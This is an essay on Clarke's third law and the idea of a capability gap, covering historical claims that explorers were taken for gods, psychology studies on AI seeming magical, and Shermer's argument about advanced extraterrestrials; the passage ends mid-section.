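# Could advanced technology appear godlike? The idea of a capability gap

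## Clarke's third law and what a capability gap is

A technology can be so far beyond the people who encounter it that they take it for magic, or take its owners for gods. Writers have applied this idea to time travellers, visitors from older civilisations in space, and machines that might one day think better than people do. Its best-known statement is the third law of the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008): "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Clarke's third law is an adage rather than a law of nature, and it doesn't specify how advanced the technology must be, what it must be advanced at, or who must be unable to distinguish it from magic. The idea of a capability gap, the difference between what two parties can do, helps to answer these questions.

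### Where the law comes from

Clarke's numbering grew up by accident. As SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* tells it, the 1962 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, his book of essays on what technology might eventually achieve, had a single "Clarke's Law": a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The same chapter contained the remark that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. The French translation promoted that remark to a second law. The third first appeared in print in a letter to the journal *Science* on 19 January 1968, and Clarke added it to the book in a footnote to the 1973 revision. He joked there that he would stop at three, since three had been enough for Newton. (He later added a fourth.)

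Clarke's third law first appeared in print in a letter about hypothetical visitors with a long technological head start. Clarke was correcting someone who, writing to *Science*, had credited his first law to Isaac Asimov. Baker (2009) quotes the letter in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, a discussion thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In it, Clarke called his third law "even more appropriate to the UFO discussion". He predicted that travel between the stars would turn out to be fairly simple engineering two or three centuries after people learned to control nuclear fusion, so the real mystery was why no genuine UFOs had shown up.

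It is less clear whether Clarke coined the law for the letter. He called it his "Third" law as though it already existed, and Baker could not tell whether he meant to introduce it there. Prucher (2009), in the same *Clarke's Laws* thread, pointed to a May 1967 lecture, transcribed in 1972, as the possible ultimate source. A collection of quotations titled *laws* gives the wording from "Technology and the Future", an essay in Clarke's 1972 book *Report on Planet Three* that is probably the printed version of that lecture. The law therefore dates firmly to 1968 and plausibly to 1967. The numbering caught on well before the revised book came out. Shapiro (2009), also in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, passed on a message showing that *Time* printed all three laws in July 1968.

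The idea is much older than Clarke's law. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law*, an essay on the law in fiction, quotes the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who observed that "many secrets of art and nature are thought by the unlearned to be magical". Bacon's version is clumsier than Clarke's but better in one respect, because he specified the observer, which Clarke did not do.

### Two classes of machine

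The chapter that now contains the law is about why able people keep declaring feasible things impossible. Clarke argued that they sometimes have all the facts but lack the nerve to accept what they imply. He was more interested in cases where the vital fact was still undiscovered. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn what the stars are made of. Within half a century of his death, the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off, had proved him wrong. Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to imagine it.

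On Clarke's account, physics brought one such surprise after another from 1895 onwards, and as a result modern machines fall into two classes. His test, reprinted with the rest of the chapter in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke*, was to imagine showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. The materials and precise workmanship of a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter would astonish them, but all four would understand how the machines worked, and Leonardo would recognise several from his notebooks. They would not understand a television set, an electronic computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar installation, because they had no concept of an electron beam, a transistor or the splitting of an atom. Some machines have parts in both classes, and Clarke conceded that the four would feel at home with the engines only as long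 as they stayed away from the electrical systems.

Clarke insisted that complexity has nothing to do with whether a technology seems like magic, and his example was a very simple device. Suppose a scientist of the late nineteenth century were told about two pieces of a metal called uranium-235 that do nothing when held apart but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when suddenly brought together. (The atoms of uranium-235 split easily, and each one that splits can set off others, provided there is enough of the metal in one place.) Clarke imagined the scientist replying that this was magic, not science. By 1890 the scientist could have given reasons. Energy had to come from a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring, compressed gas, a flywheel or some other known source, and here there was none. The amount of energy would also have seemed absurd, since it was more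 than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction yields. Better training in the physics of the day would only have strengthened the scientist's disbelief. Clarke thought almost all scientists would still have laughed at the idea as late as 1940, when they knew that the nucleus held energy but expected to need elaborate electrical machinery to release it.

In the foreword to the 1999 edition, which Arsov excerpts in *Quotes* (2025), Clarke used himself as an example. He wrote that in 1962 he would have believed that a book-sized object could hold a whole library, but not that its owner could instantly find any word in it and display it in scores of typefaces. He was a professional futurist looking less than forty years ahead, and the device's basic parts (computers and transistors) already existed.

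The division between the two classes is less clear than Clarke suggested. He also listed sound recording, along with X-rays and nuclear energy, among inventions that nobody had foreseen. Yet an early phonograph recorded sound with a needle that cut a groove as a voice made it vibrate, and Archimedes would probably have understood the explanation in an afternoon. People can fail to foresee an invention and still understand it as soon as they see it, and it seems like magic only when they can't understand it.

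Clarke's third law is also hard to refute. Barry Gehm's corollary, recorded in the SF Encyclopedia, is that any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced. This is logically the same claim, but it makes the difficulty easier to see. If someone produces an extremely advanced machine that looks like a machine, a defender of the law can always answer that it wasn't advanced enough. Without a separate measure of "advanced", the law is close to a definition, and it can't be used to work out how far ahead a civilisation or a mind would have to be, or in what respect.

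### Capability, and the gap between two parties

From here on, a capability means what a party can achieve in a stated class of tasks, with stated resources and in a stated time. The party may be a person, a company, a civilisation or a machine. A capability gap is the difference between two parties' capabilities on the same tasks, with the resources and time specified for both. The size of the gap can change completely if the tasks, resources or time change.

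Suppose two people have to multiply pairs of ten-digit numbers, one with a laptop and the other with pencil and paper, and the one with the pencil needs ten minutes per pair. If the time limit is one second, the gap is total, since one always succeeds and the other never does. If they have an hour for a single pair, both succeed and there is effectively no gap. If the job is a million pairs, the laptop still needs only a moment, but the person with the pencil needs about 167,000 hours, which is more than eighty years of full-time work and impossible for one person. A thousand clerks with pencils could finish it in about four weeks. The gap changes with the amount of arithmetic, the time limit and the staff, even though each multiplication is equally hard throughout.

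Clarke gave a more dramatic case in *When Earthman and Alien Meet* (1968), the *Playboy* article to which his letter referred readers. He wrote that existing rockets could send payloads weighing tons to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about a quarter of a million years. In a sense, then, humanity in 1968 could reach the stars given unlimited time, but it was nowhere near doing so within a human lifetime. Clarke added that the stars would not seem very far away to beings with unlimited life spans, and such beings might count as a starfaring civilisation with engines little better than ours.

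The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, late 1968), Clarke predicted that machines would eventually make most human talents unsaleable, except those of handymen, gardeners, construction workers and fishermen, whose jobs demand dexterity and adaptability because no two tasks are quite the same. He may have been wrong about those jobs, but he was right that one party can be far behind another at calculation and still be better at pruning roses. Saying only that A is "far ahead of" B leaves this out.

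### Equipment, knowledge and mental ability

Two gaps of the same size can have quite different causes, and the cause decides what would close them.

A person without a calculator is behind a person who has one, but the difference disappears once both have one. This is a gap in equipment, and it can hold back an entire society. According to Clarke, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, and the government eventually gave him £17,000 to build a machine. He never completed it because nobody at the time had machine tools that could cut gears precisely enough.

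Archimedes in front of a nuclear reactor would have the opposite problem, because he would have the machine but not the ideas behind it. This is a gap in knowledge, and it closes when someone teaches him. Clarke obscured this when he wrote that anyone born before the twentieth century, "whatever his degree of education or intelligence", would lack the mental framework for such devices, which can't be literally true. Ernest Rutherford, whom Clarke credited with laying bare the structure of the atom, was born in 1871, and Lise Meitner, who helped to explain how uranium splits, was born in 1878. They acquired the framework and built a good part of it, and there is no obvious reason why Archimedes could not have acquired it too, given a patient tutor and some years.

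People can begin to close some gaps in knowledge without a teacher. Clarke imagined Americans of Abraham Lincoln's time receiving television broadcasts from the 1960s. Much of what they saw would baffle them, but they would learn that heavier-than-air machines can fly and see how those machines were shaped. They would also see telephones and electric light in use, which would be enough to set scientists on the right track, because Clarke estimated that knowing something can be done is more than half the work of doing it.

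Neither remedy would work for a chimpanzee at the same reactor. Even with the entire control room and years of instruction, it would not learn to run the plant, because the gap is in mental ability. Here too the task matters, since a trainer could probably teach the animal to pull a lever when a red light comes on, but not to explain why the light came on. Philosophers disagree about whether any mind could exceed human minds in the way that human minds exceed a chimpanzee's.

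Real gaps can have mixed causes. Archimedes, fully taught, would still have no enriched uranium and no industry to make it, so his gap would become one like Babbage's. Teaching also takes time. If the task is to shut down a failing reactor within the hour, a pupil who needs ten years of physics is no more use than one who could never learn. In some cases, nobody can test whether teaching would close the gap. Clarke compared a human race that intercepts signals from a supercivilisation to Neanderthals confronted by New York City, and feared that the shock might make people give up the struggle. Nobody knows whether a Neanderthal child brought up in New York could have learned to be an electrician, so nobody can say how much of that gap is knowledge and how much is ability.

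### Seeming godlike and being all-powerful

Clarke wrote of magic, and others have gone further; the science writer Michael Shermer replaced magic with God. Both claims are about an impression, which depends on the observer as much as on the thing observed. A reactor that appears godlike to one person can look like plumbing to an engineer.

Whether a technology seems godlike doesn't depend only on the size of the capability gap. The University of Warwick's survey of fiction includes Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), in which an ordinary nineteenth-century engineer is sent back in time and passes for a wizard. His advantage is almost all knowledge, which his hosts could in principle have learned. In many other stories the gap is enormous but inspires no worship. Characters in *Doctor Who*, for example, meet technology they can't explain and still assume that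 it is technology. These stories aren't evidence of how real people behave, but they do show that failing to understand something is different from taking it for magic. Clarke considered a far wider gap when he compared us to bees and asked what they know of their keeper. He thought we might never be aware of beings that collected solar systems as a child collects stamps, so a gap that wide might leave no impression at all.

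A capability gap, however large, does not amount to omnipotence or omniscience. Omnipotence is the power to do anything or, on a common philosophical reading, anything that involves no contradiction. Omniscience is knowledge of everything there is to know. Clarke mentions a legendary image of it, the brazen head associated with Roger Bacon, which could answer any question about past, present or future. Omnipotence and omniscience are absolute, whereas a capability gap is a relation between two parties. However many wonders an observer sees, there may be a further task at which the wonder-worker fails. In the uranium example, it seemed to the scientist of 1890 that someone had created energy from nothing, which would have been a miracle in the full sense. He was right that energy has to come from somewhere, but it came from the nucleus, a source he did not know about, and the device obeyed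 the law of conservation. Clarke's imagined aliens have limits as well. He thought it highly probable, though not certain, that no material object can ever exceed the speed of light, whoever builds it.

The same distinction applies to artificial minds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is a system far more capable than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary in where they set the bar. Both terms describe capability gaps, the first close to zero and the second very large, and neither involves unlimited power or knowledge. A very large gap is easily mistaken for an unlimited one. Clarke's *The Mind of the Machine* discusses the "ultraintelligent machine" of the British mathematician Irving John Good, an early name for much the same thing as superintelligence,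 and reports Good's hope that machines surpassing human intelligence will be able to answer every question people ask and solve every human problem. Surpassing human intelligence doesn't imply this, just as adults are more capable than four-year-olds at nearly everything but still can't answer many of the questions four-year-olds ask.

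## When people take superior technology for magic or for the work of gods

According to Clarke's law, an observer can't tell a sufficiently advanced technology from magic. It doesn't follow that the observer will believe in the magic, or even worship whoever brought it, though people often read the law as predicting this. The best-known stories cited for that prediction, about Captain Cook, Hernán Cortés and the "cargo cults" of the Pacific, are also weaker evidence than they look.

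### Who is looking, for how long, and what else it could be

"Indistinguishable" means little until someone specifies who the observer is, how much inspection they get and which explanations they are choosing between.

People can often tell that something is technology long before they understand it. Someone who has never come across a portable radio and hears one from across the room for ten seconds can't rule out a spirit, a trick or a tiny person inside. If they spend an afternoon taking it apart, they can rule out the tiny person. Over a month, they would notice that the voice fades in deep valleys and stops when the battery runs down, and that the radio works equally well for anyone who turns the knob. They would still know nothing about radio waves, but they would have good reason to think the radio was a tool.

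Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how the choice of explanations matters. Suppose the observer is weighing magic (M) against technology (T) after seeing some evidence (E):

P(M | E) / P(T | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | T)] × [P(M) / P(T)]

The left-hand side is the odds of magic against technology after the observer has seen the evidence, and P(M) / P(T) is the odds beforehand. The ratio in the first bracket measures how much better magic predicts the evidence than technology does. If the two are strictly indistinguishable, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Two people who know equally little about radios can therefore observe the same one and disagree about it without either making a mistake, if one began at a thousand to one against magic and the other, who regards spirits as an everyday cause of events, began at even odds.

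The ratio has to be well above 1 to move someone towards magic as the explanation, and it is often that high because the observer has made an error about T. They estimate how likely the effect would be given the technologies they know about, get a figure close to zero, and forget to allow for technologies they don't know about. Clarke's imagined scientist of 1890 made this error about uranium.

Shermer argues in Scientific American's *Belief in Aliens May Be a Religious Impulse* that instruments that detect natural forces could never find a supernatural God, so anything they did find would have to be a natural being, however advanced. If he is right, inspecting a visitor could show that it was a machine but never that it was a god. But his argument applies only to a god who is by definition beyond detection. Many people have worshipped gods who appear in person, eat and even die, and for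 them, whether a visitor is a god is an ordinary question of fact.

### From a strange effect to a god

A person must take several steps to conclude that an effect is the work of a god, and can stop at any of them. First, they must find the effect strange. A child who has grown up with video calls does not find them strange. Second, they must fail to find an ordinary explanation, but a rough analogy is often enough to provide one. Anyone who knows canoes can see that a sailing ship is a large boat. Third, they must go from "I know of no ordinary cause" to "there is no ordinary cause". Many people never take this step because they are content not to know.

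They also need a supernatural explanation that fits, usually a particular spirit or god with known habits. People without gods may use another kind of explanation. Shermer describes experiments by the psychologist Clay Routledge and his colleagues, who found that atheists and agnostics were more likely than religious people to believe in intelligent aliens. People who had just read an essay arguing that human life is meaningless were also more likely to believe in them than people who had read one on the limitations of computers.

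The inference from magic to a god is even less reliable. Someone with a marvellous object might be a god, but they might also be a sorcerer, a priest who received it from a god, a thief or a rich foreigner. An observer can therefore be certain that an object is magical and still think its holder is an ordinary human.

Historical cases are hard to judge because the visitors usually wrote the accounts of what people believed at first contact. They relied on poor interpreters and had reasons to like being taken for gods. They also used "god" to translate words such as the Hawaiian *akua* and the Aztec (Nahuatl) *teotl*, which cover a wider range of sacred or powerful beings than the English word does.

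### Captain Cook and Lono

The British explorer James Cook returned to the Hawaiian Islands in November 1778 and landed at Kealakekua Bay in January 1779. The Hawaiians received him with elaborate ceremonies and called him Lono, the name of one of their main gods. He left in early February, came back within days to repair a mast, and died in a fight on the shore on 14 February.

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued, mainly from the calendar, that the Hawaiians saw Cook as a manifestation of Lono. In Times Higher Education's summary, Cook's arrival coincided with the Makahiki, the New Year festival at which Lono returns from exile, and he left as it ended. A damaged mast then forced him to come back out of season. On Sahlins's reading, a god who returned at the wrong time was a threat to the king, which helps to explain why the Hawaiians killed him. Superior technology plays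 little part in this argument. Even the ships matter partly because their sails resembled the white barkcloth that hung from Lono's image.

Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist at Princeton, rejected the claim that Hawaiians took Cook for a god in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). He thought they had treated Cook as a chief who bore the name Lono, and in his view the deification was a European myth. Ian Hacking's review "Aloha, aloha", in the London Review of Books, summarizes the thesis as saying that British and other foreign chroniclers then imposed this myth on the Hawaiians' own memory of events. Obeyesekere argued more generally that Hawaiians had as much practical sense as anyone else, and could see that Cook spoke no Hawaiian, knew none of the rituals and commanded a crew of hungry sailors.

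Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995). According to Kirkus Reviews, he found it ludicrous to credit the Hawaiians with a "practical rationality" that would have ruled out the identification. Sahlins argued that whether a conclusion is sensible depends on what a culture believes exists, and that Obeyesekere was presenting European common sense as universal. He had already defended his reading in *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989) against three Danish critics, who claimed that the Makahiki rites did not yet exist in the form his reading required.

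The eyewitness evidence doesn't settle whether the Hawaiians took Cook for a god. Happy Dancing, a newsletter that reviews the dispute, quotes Cook's officer James King, who thought they saw Cook as "a being of a superior nature", which falls short of calling him a god. King also recorded that, after the killing, Hawaiians who brought back part of Cook's body asked when Lono would return, which better supports Sahlins. The detailed Hawaiian accounts date from decades later, after missionaries had arrived, so they can't easily show what people believed in 1779.

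The two positions may be closer than they sound. Some scholars of the Pacific hold that a Hawaiian name connected its bearer with whatever else it named, so a chief called Lono was already connected, in some sense, with the god. In that case, the choice between "god" and "chief" comes partly from English. The Hawaiian historian Lilikalā Kame‘eleihiwa had little patience with the subject. In her review of Obeyesekere's book, she wrote that the best part of Cook's visit was "that we killed him" and that most Hawaiians find him rather uninteresting.

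Sahlins seems to have the better case that some Hawaiians, especially Lono's priests, treated Cook as Lono in a religious sense. But if they did, it was because he arrived at the right time and took part in the right ceremonies. A captain who arrived at another time with the same ships and guns might have been treated only as a powerful foreigner, so Cook's reception is poor evidence that superior technology makes people look like gods.

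### Cortés and a story that came later

In the traditional story, the Aztec emperor Moctezuma took Hernán Cortés for a returning god in 1519, usually Quetzalcoatl, and gave up his empire almost without a fight. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) begins with one of the first printed versions of the claim. Francisco López de Gómara, who had been Cortés's chaplain and secretary in Spain but had never been to the Americas, wrote in 1552 that Indians came to gape at the Spaniards' clothes, weapons and horses and said, "These men are gods!"

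The main argument against the story is that Cortés never mentioned being welcomed as a god in the letters he wrote at the time, though he was not a modest man. Townsend makes this point, according to Globeistan's *Fifth Sun by Camilla Townsend review*. The story began to circulate decades later, and it suited the Spanish because it left them little to feel guilty about. Some Nahuatl accounts support it, but Indigenous scholars who had studied under Franciscan friars compiled the most famous of them a generation after the conquest, when the survivors had a defeat to explain and could blame it on their dead emperor.

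Townsend argues that the Aztecs attributed the Spanish advantage largely to equipment, such as steel, horses and ocean-going ships. During the siege of their capital, Aztec fighters tried to close the gap by fixing captured Spanish swords to long poles and using them against the cavalry. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that awe paralysed them.

The historian Matthew Restall also argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma's supposed speech of surrender was a courteous welcome. Nahuatl etiquette called for a host to speak with great deference, and Cortés had good legal reasons to tell his king that the emperor had submitted freely.

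The Spaniards reported that people called them *teules*, their version of *teotl*. Some historians still think that many people addressed the Spaniards as gods at first, but that the elite soon realised they were mortal. The evidence allows for some early confusion, or for people using a broad word for dangerous strangers, but it gives little support to the story that an emperor surrendered to a god.

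### First contact in the New Guinea highlands

The evidence from New Guinea is better, because both sides left testimony. From 1930, the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy, his brothers and their companions walked into the highlands, where roughly a million people lived in an area outsiders had thought nearly empty. Leahy took photographs and shot film. About fifty years later, Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed highlanders who remembered his arrival, and used the interviews in the documentary *First Contact* (1983) and a later book.

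Many highlanders said they had taken the strangers for spirits, often for dead relatives who had returned. The strangers' pale skin fitted existing ideas about the dead, but people also recognised lost relatives among Leahy's carriers, who were New Guineans from other districts. Guns and machines therefore can't have been the only reason for the belief. Highlanders needed to explain the arrival of people from beyond the world they knew, and the only explanation they had was that the dead had returned.

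People began to change their minds when they saw that the strangers had ordinary bodies. In the best-known story, a man hid and watched one of them relieve himself, and people then inspected the excrement and found that it smelled like their own. Women who had sex with the strangers also concluded that they were human men.

In some places this seems to have taken only days, though other people held on to the idea for longer. Recollections fifty years old can't give exact times, and the interviewees may have polished some of their stories, but the order of events is still informative. Highlanders had worked out that the owners of the rifles and aeroplanes were human well before they could explain either machine. They then traded food and labour for steel tools and for the seashells that the Leahys flew in, much as people deal with any rich foreigner.

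### Cargo movements

In the popular account of cargo cults, Pacific islanders saw aircraft deliver huge amounts of goods during the Second World War. When the soldiers left, the islanders built bamboo control towers and waited for the planes to return. Writers often use this story as an example of people mistaking technology for magic.

The anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom, who worked on the island of Tanna in what is now Vanuatu, warned in *Cargo Cult* (1993) against taking the cargo cult story at face value. The phrase "cargo cult" first appeared in print in 1945 in *Pacific Islands Monthly*, a magazine for the colonial community, as a label for something settlers feared. Officials and planters could apply it to almost any local movement that caused trouble. Lindstrom argued that the story's popularity reveals at least as much about Western longing for consumer goods as about Melanesians.

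Some of the movements sought political independence, some sought to revive customs that missionaries had suppressed, and many wanted Europeans to treat their members as moral equals. Several began before the war. On Tanna, people were following a figure called John Frum before American troops reached the islands.

Some movements did use ritual to obtain manufactured goods. But their members commonly believed that ancestors or deities made the goods, and that Europeans had learned the secret or were intercepting the deliveries. On this view, Europeans were privileged people or thieves, not gods. The belief was also fairly reasonable, since the islanders saw crates arrive and saw that the Europeans around them didn't make the contents, but had no chance to visit a factory.

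### Experiments on AI

Researchers who study reactions to AI can ask people directly instead of relying on accounts by chaplains and ships' officers. But their participants know that companies build these systems, so the researchers are studying a milder impression than any in the stories above.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, ran seven studies on whether people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. In general they were, contrary to what most people predicted when asked. In two of the studies, the researchers also measured how magical AI seemed. In the first, 1,006 Americans, recruited to match the national population, took a 25-question test about AI, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as that AI seems like wizardry or seems supernatural. Magic scores were on average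 0.09 points lower for each extra correct answer, or about 0.9 points lower for ten. In the second, 1,000 people took a 17-question test, and each extra correct answer was associated with scores 0.13 points lower for magic and 0.14 points lower for awe.

These effects are real but modest. They correspond to correlations of about −0.34 and −0.21 for magic, so knowledge of AI accounted for roughly 11% and 4% of the variation in how magical people found it.

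In the second of these studies, people who knew less about AI also rated it less capable, by 0.07 points per question, and feared it more. So how magical people find a technology is a poor measure of how powerful they think it is.

The kind of task matters too. In another study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do various jobs. Half saw jobs that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and half saw matched jobs, such as checking the piece's facts. For each extra correct answer on the AI test, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower for the "human" jobs and 0.08 points higher for the others. Tully and colleagues conclude that AI seems magical when it does something people thought required a person. The results fit that explanation well, but the study didn't measure whether AI seemed magical. It also measured what people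 knew about AI without teaching them anything, so it can't show that learning about AI makes it seem less magical.

In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) looked for a closer link with religion by randomly assigning 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. Readers found the two sets about equally impressive, but those who read about AI associated the advances less with laws of nature (a difference of 1.56 on the rating scale) and reported less religious conviction afterwards (a difference of 0.71). Jackson and colleagues suggest that people see AI, like God, as operating outside natural law, which is a bold reading of the laws-of-nature measure. One of the scientific items was a finding about a language area of the brain, which is a discovery about nature, whereas ChatGPT is a product. People might also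 associate a suspension bridge less with discovering laws of nature, without thinking it supernatural. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that being associated with laws of nature differs from being constrained by them.

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in all. People prompted to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on things like food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright supported the explanation that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advisers less appealing. They also tested whether AI benefits from seeming mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for it. So even if the main finding is right, it isn't evidence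 that AI looks divine.

The effect is in doubt. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five online experiments and concluded that the evidence was less compelling than the original paper had claimed. A public record of replications, FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five, and none of the five effects differed statistically from zero. The team did not repeat the other three experiments. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, pointed to differences in how well participants followed the instructions and in what they already thought of AI. Those differences might explain the results, but another reported effect of reminding people of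 God has also failed to replicate. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two direct replications, with 1,104 participants, that found no sign of an effect on risk-taking that nine earlier studies had all supported.

Surveys suggest a more ordinary connection between religion and AI. Many religious people who ask chatbots for moral advice seem to consult them much as they would a friend. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies. Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Most of the link came from a general habit of seeking moral advice, since religious people also asked a range of non-religious human sources more often. Taken alone, this habit accounted for 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second.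 Seeing chatbots as moral authorities explained some of the rest. A tendency to see AI as humanlike and a general deference to authority explained nothing further after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

People also use religious language about AI without anyone prompting them. For *"Blessed by the Algorithm"* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler collected tweets from people who said the algorithm had blessed them. Some had found something they liked in their feed, some had made a video that spread widely, and others had been lucky with the jobs an app offered them. Singler argued that such posts show that religious thinking persists in supposedly secular settings, contrary to the old theory that technological progress drives religion out.

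Many of the posts are jokes, and a phrase on social media can't show what its author believes, since even atheists say "thank God". But people applied this phrase to a recommendation system, which has narrow abilities and which nobody would mistake for a superintelligence. Like a god, the system hands out good and bad fortune for reasons its users can't see, and they can't argue with it. These features come from the users' dependence on the system and the company's secrecy about it. An engineer with access to the code could explain a good deal of what puzzles the users, so here a small gap in capability produces religious language because the company maintains a gap in knowledge.

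### How long the impression lasts

How long people go on believing that a visitor is a god or a spirit depends on what they think gods and spirits are like, because closer inspection ends the belief only if it reveals something the belief rules out. The highlanders of New Guinea didn't expect spirits to defecate, so they soon had evidence against the idea. If Sahlins is right, the Hawaiians believed that the god Lono died and came back every year, which meant that Cook's death didn't rule out his being Lono, and some of them still identified him with the god afterward.

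In both the highlands and Mexico, the evidence that the visitors were mortal came mainly from their bodies. An artificial mind has no such body, so its users would have to rely on its mistakes, breakdowns and need for electricity. These are good evidence that it is a machine, but they are easy to overlook if it rarely fails.

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, thinks people might come to treat a superintelligence as infallible for this sort of reason. He says it could not have unlimited power, but would seem to because it could do so many things. He makes a conceptual argument without data, and his best example weighs against it. He observes that nobody checks a calculator's multiplication, even when it is an unbranded one that costs a dollar, and he calls this a narrow "technological omnipotence". But nobody is in awe of a calculator. People can trust a machine completely and still find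 it boring, and a few decades of familiarity seem to have been enough for this, even though most users couldn't explain how the circuits work.

The effect of teaching people about AI is less clear. Tully and colleagues expect people to become less receptive to AI as they learn more about it, because it will seem less magical. In a small supplementary study by Jackson and colleagues, however, 76 business executives were more convinced after a day-long seminar on AI that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature. Both could be right if the seminar mostly taught the executives what AI can do, while Tully's tests measured how well people understood how it works. A demonstration can impress people without explaining how the machine works. Tully and colleagues call for research on whether teaching people about AI changes their attitudes, and whether it matters what they are taught.

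## How far ahead an older civilisation could be

In *Shermer's Last Law*, Michael Shermer (2002) adapted Clarke's law to claim that "any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is indistinguishable from God". He argued that any extraterrestrials we met would be far enough ahead of us for this to apply.

### Shermer's argument

Shermer argues that biological evolution needs many generations to alter a species, whereas people can invent something and spread it within one. By his count, it took 10,000 years to get from the dawn of civilisation to the aeroplane, but only 66 more to reach the Moon. Two civilisations close in age by the standards of evolution could therefore be very far apart in technology.

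Shermer argues that we are very unlikely to meet a civilisation about as advanced as ours, because space is so large and empty. At more than 38,000 miles per hour, the Voyager 1 probe would need over 75,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri. *Shermer's Last Law*, a shorter version from Edge, adds that the visitors would not be behind us either. Shermer considers a million years a realistic lead. He compares the meeting to handing a computer and a mobile phone to a member of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, from a million years ago.

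Western religions typically describe God as omniscient and omnipotent. Shermer concludes that we couldn't distinguish a God who has these traits absolutely from an alien who merely has far more knowledge and power than we do.

The premise about technology holds for the last few centuries, but Shermer's own figures show that the fast change is recent, since nearly all of those 10,000 years passed without an aeroplane. We can't predict the next million years from them.

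An argument from timing is stronger than the Voyager example, which shows that nobody with our rockets could visit us, but not that a civilisation at our level couldn't send a radio signal. If civilisations appeared at random moments over five billion years and all of them survived, only about one in 2.5 million would have appeared within a thousand years of ours, so a near-equal would be very unlikely.

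This argument depends on how long civilisations survive. If none lasts more than 10,000 years, we will never meet one a million years ahead. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) assumed that long-lived civilisations are much rarer than short-lived ones, but that the chance of contact rises at least in proportion to a civilisation's age. They found that first contact would most likely be with an older civilisation if the average lifetime could be at least *e* (about 2.7) times our own. This supports Shermer's claim that a civilisation we contacted would be ahead of us, but the gap could be much less than a million years.

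The comparison with *Homo erectus* also goes beyond Shermer's premise that technology advances faster than biology. That premise alone implies only that the visitors would have better knowledge and equipment. *Homo erectus* had a smaller brain than ours, so part of the gap between us is probably in mental ability. A fairer comparison would be a person from 50,000 years ago, whose children could have learned to use the phone as easily as anyone else's.

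### Could anyone tell such a visitor from God?

However many tasks a visitor completes, it may still fail at the next one. By Bayes' rule, its successes can't shift the odds between omnipotence and a power just great enough for those tasks, because both predict the successes equally well. But a single failure disproves omnipotence, as long as the task was logically possible and the visitor really tried.

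Shermer is right that no number of wonders could prove unlimited power, but we might still be able to tell an advanced visitor from God. In practice, a visitor who wanted to pass for God could refuse every test it expected to fail, and observers might not know whether it was unwilling or unable to pass. They would do better to look for signs of dependence, such as a need for fuel or repairs.

Many theologians would reject the comparison before any test began. For Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, God is the reason anything exists, rather than one very powerful being among others. God has no beginning and no parts, and depends on nothing. An alien has a history, is made of something and needs energy. More power would not bring it closer to being God in Aquinas's sense, just as becoming king doesn't bring a character in a novel closer to being the novelist. Shermer partly concedes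 this when he writes that a God who was only relatively more powerful than us would by definition be an extraterrestrial. Aquinas could agree and conclude that such a being isn't God.

The theological reply clarifies what "God" means but doesn't help an observer much. Nobody can see whether a visitor exists necessarily or created the universe, so people could still be wrong about who they had met. The reply also doesn't apply to gods like Zeus, whom Shermer's law fits much better than it fits the God of Aquinas.

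### How much older others could be

Shermer chose his million years as "a blink" on an evolutionary timescale and did not derive it from astronomy. Astronomers can, however, estimate how much older than Earth other Earth-like planets are.

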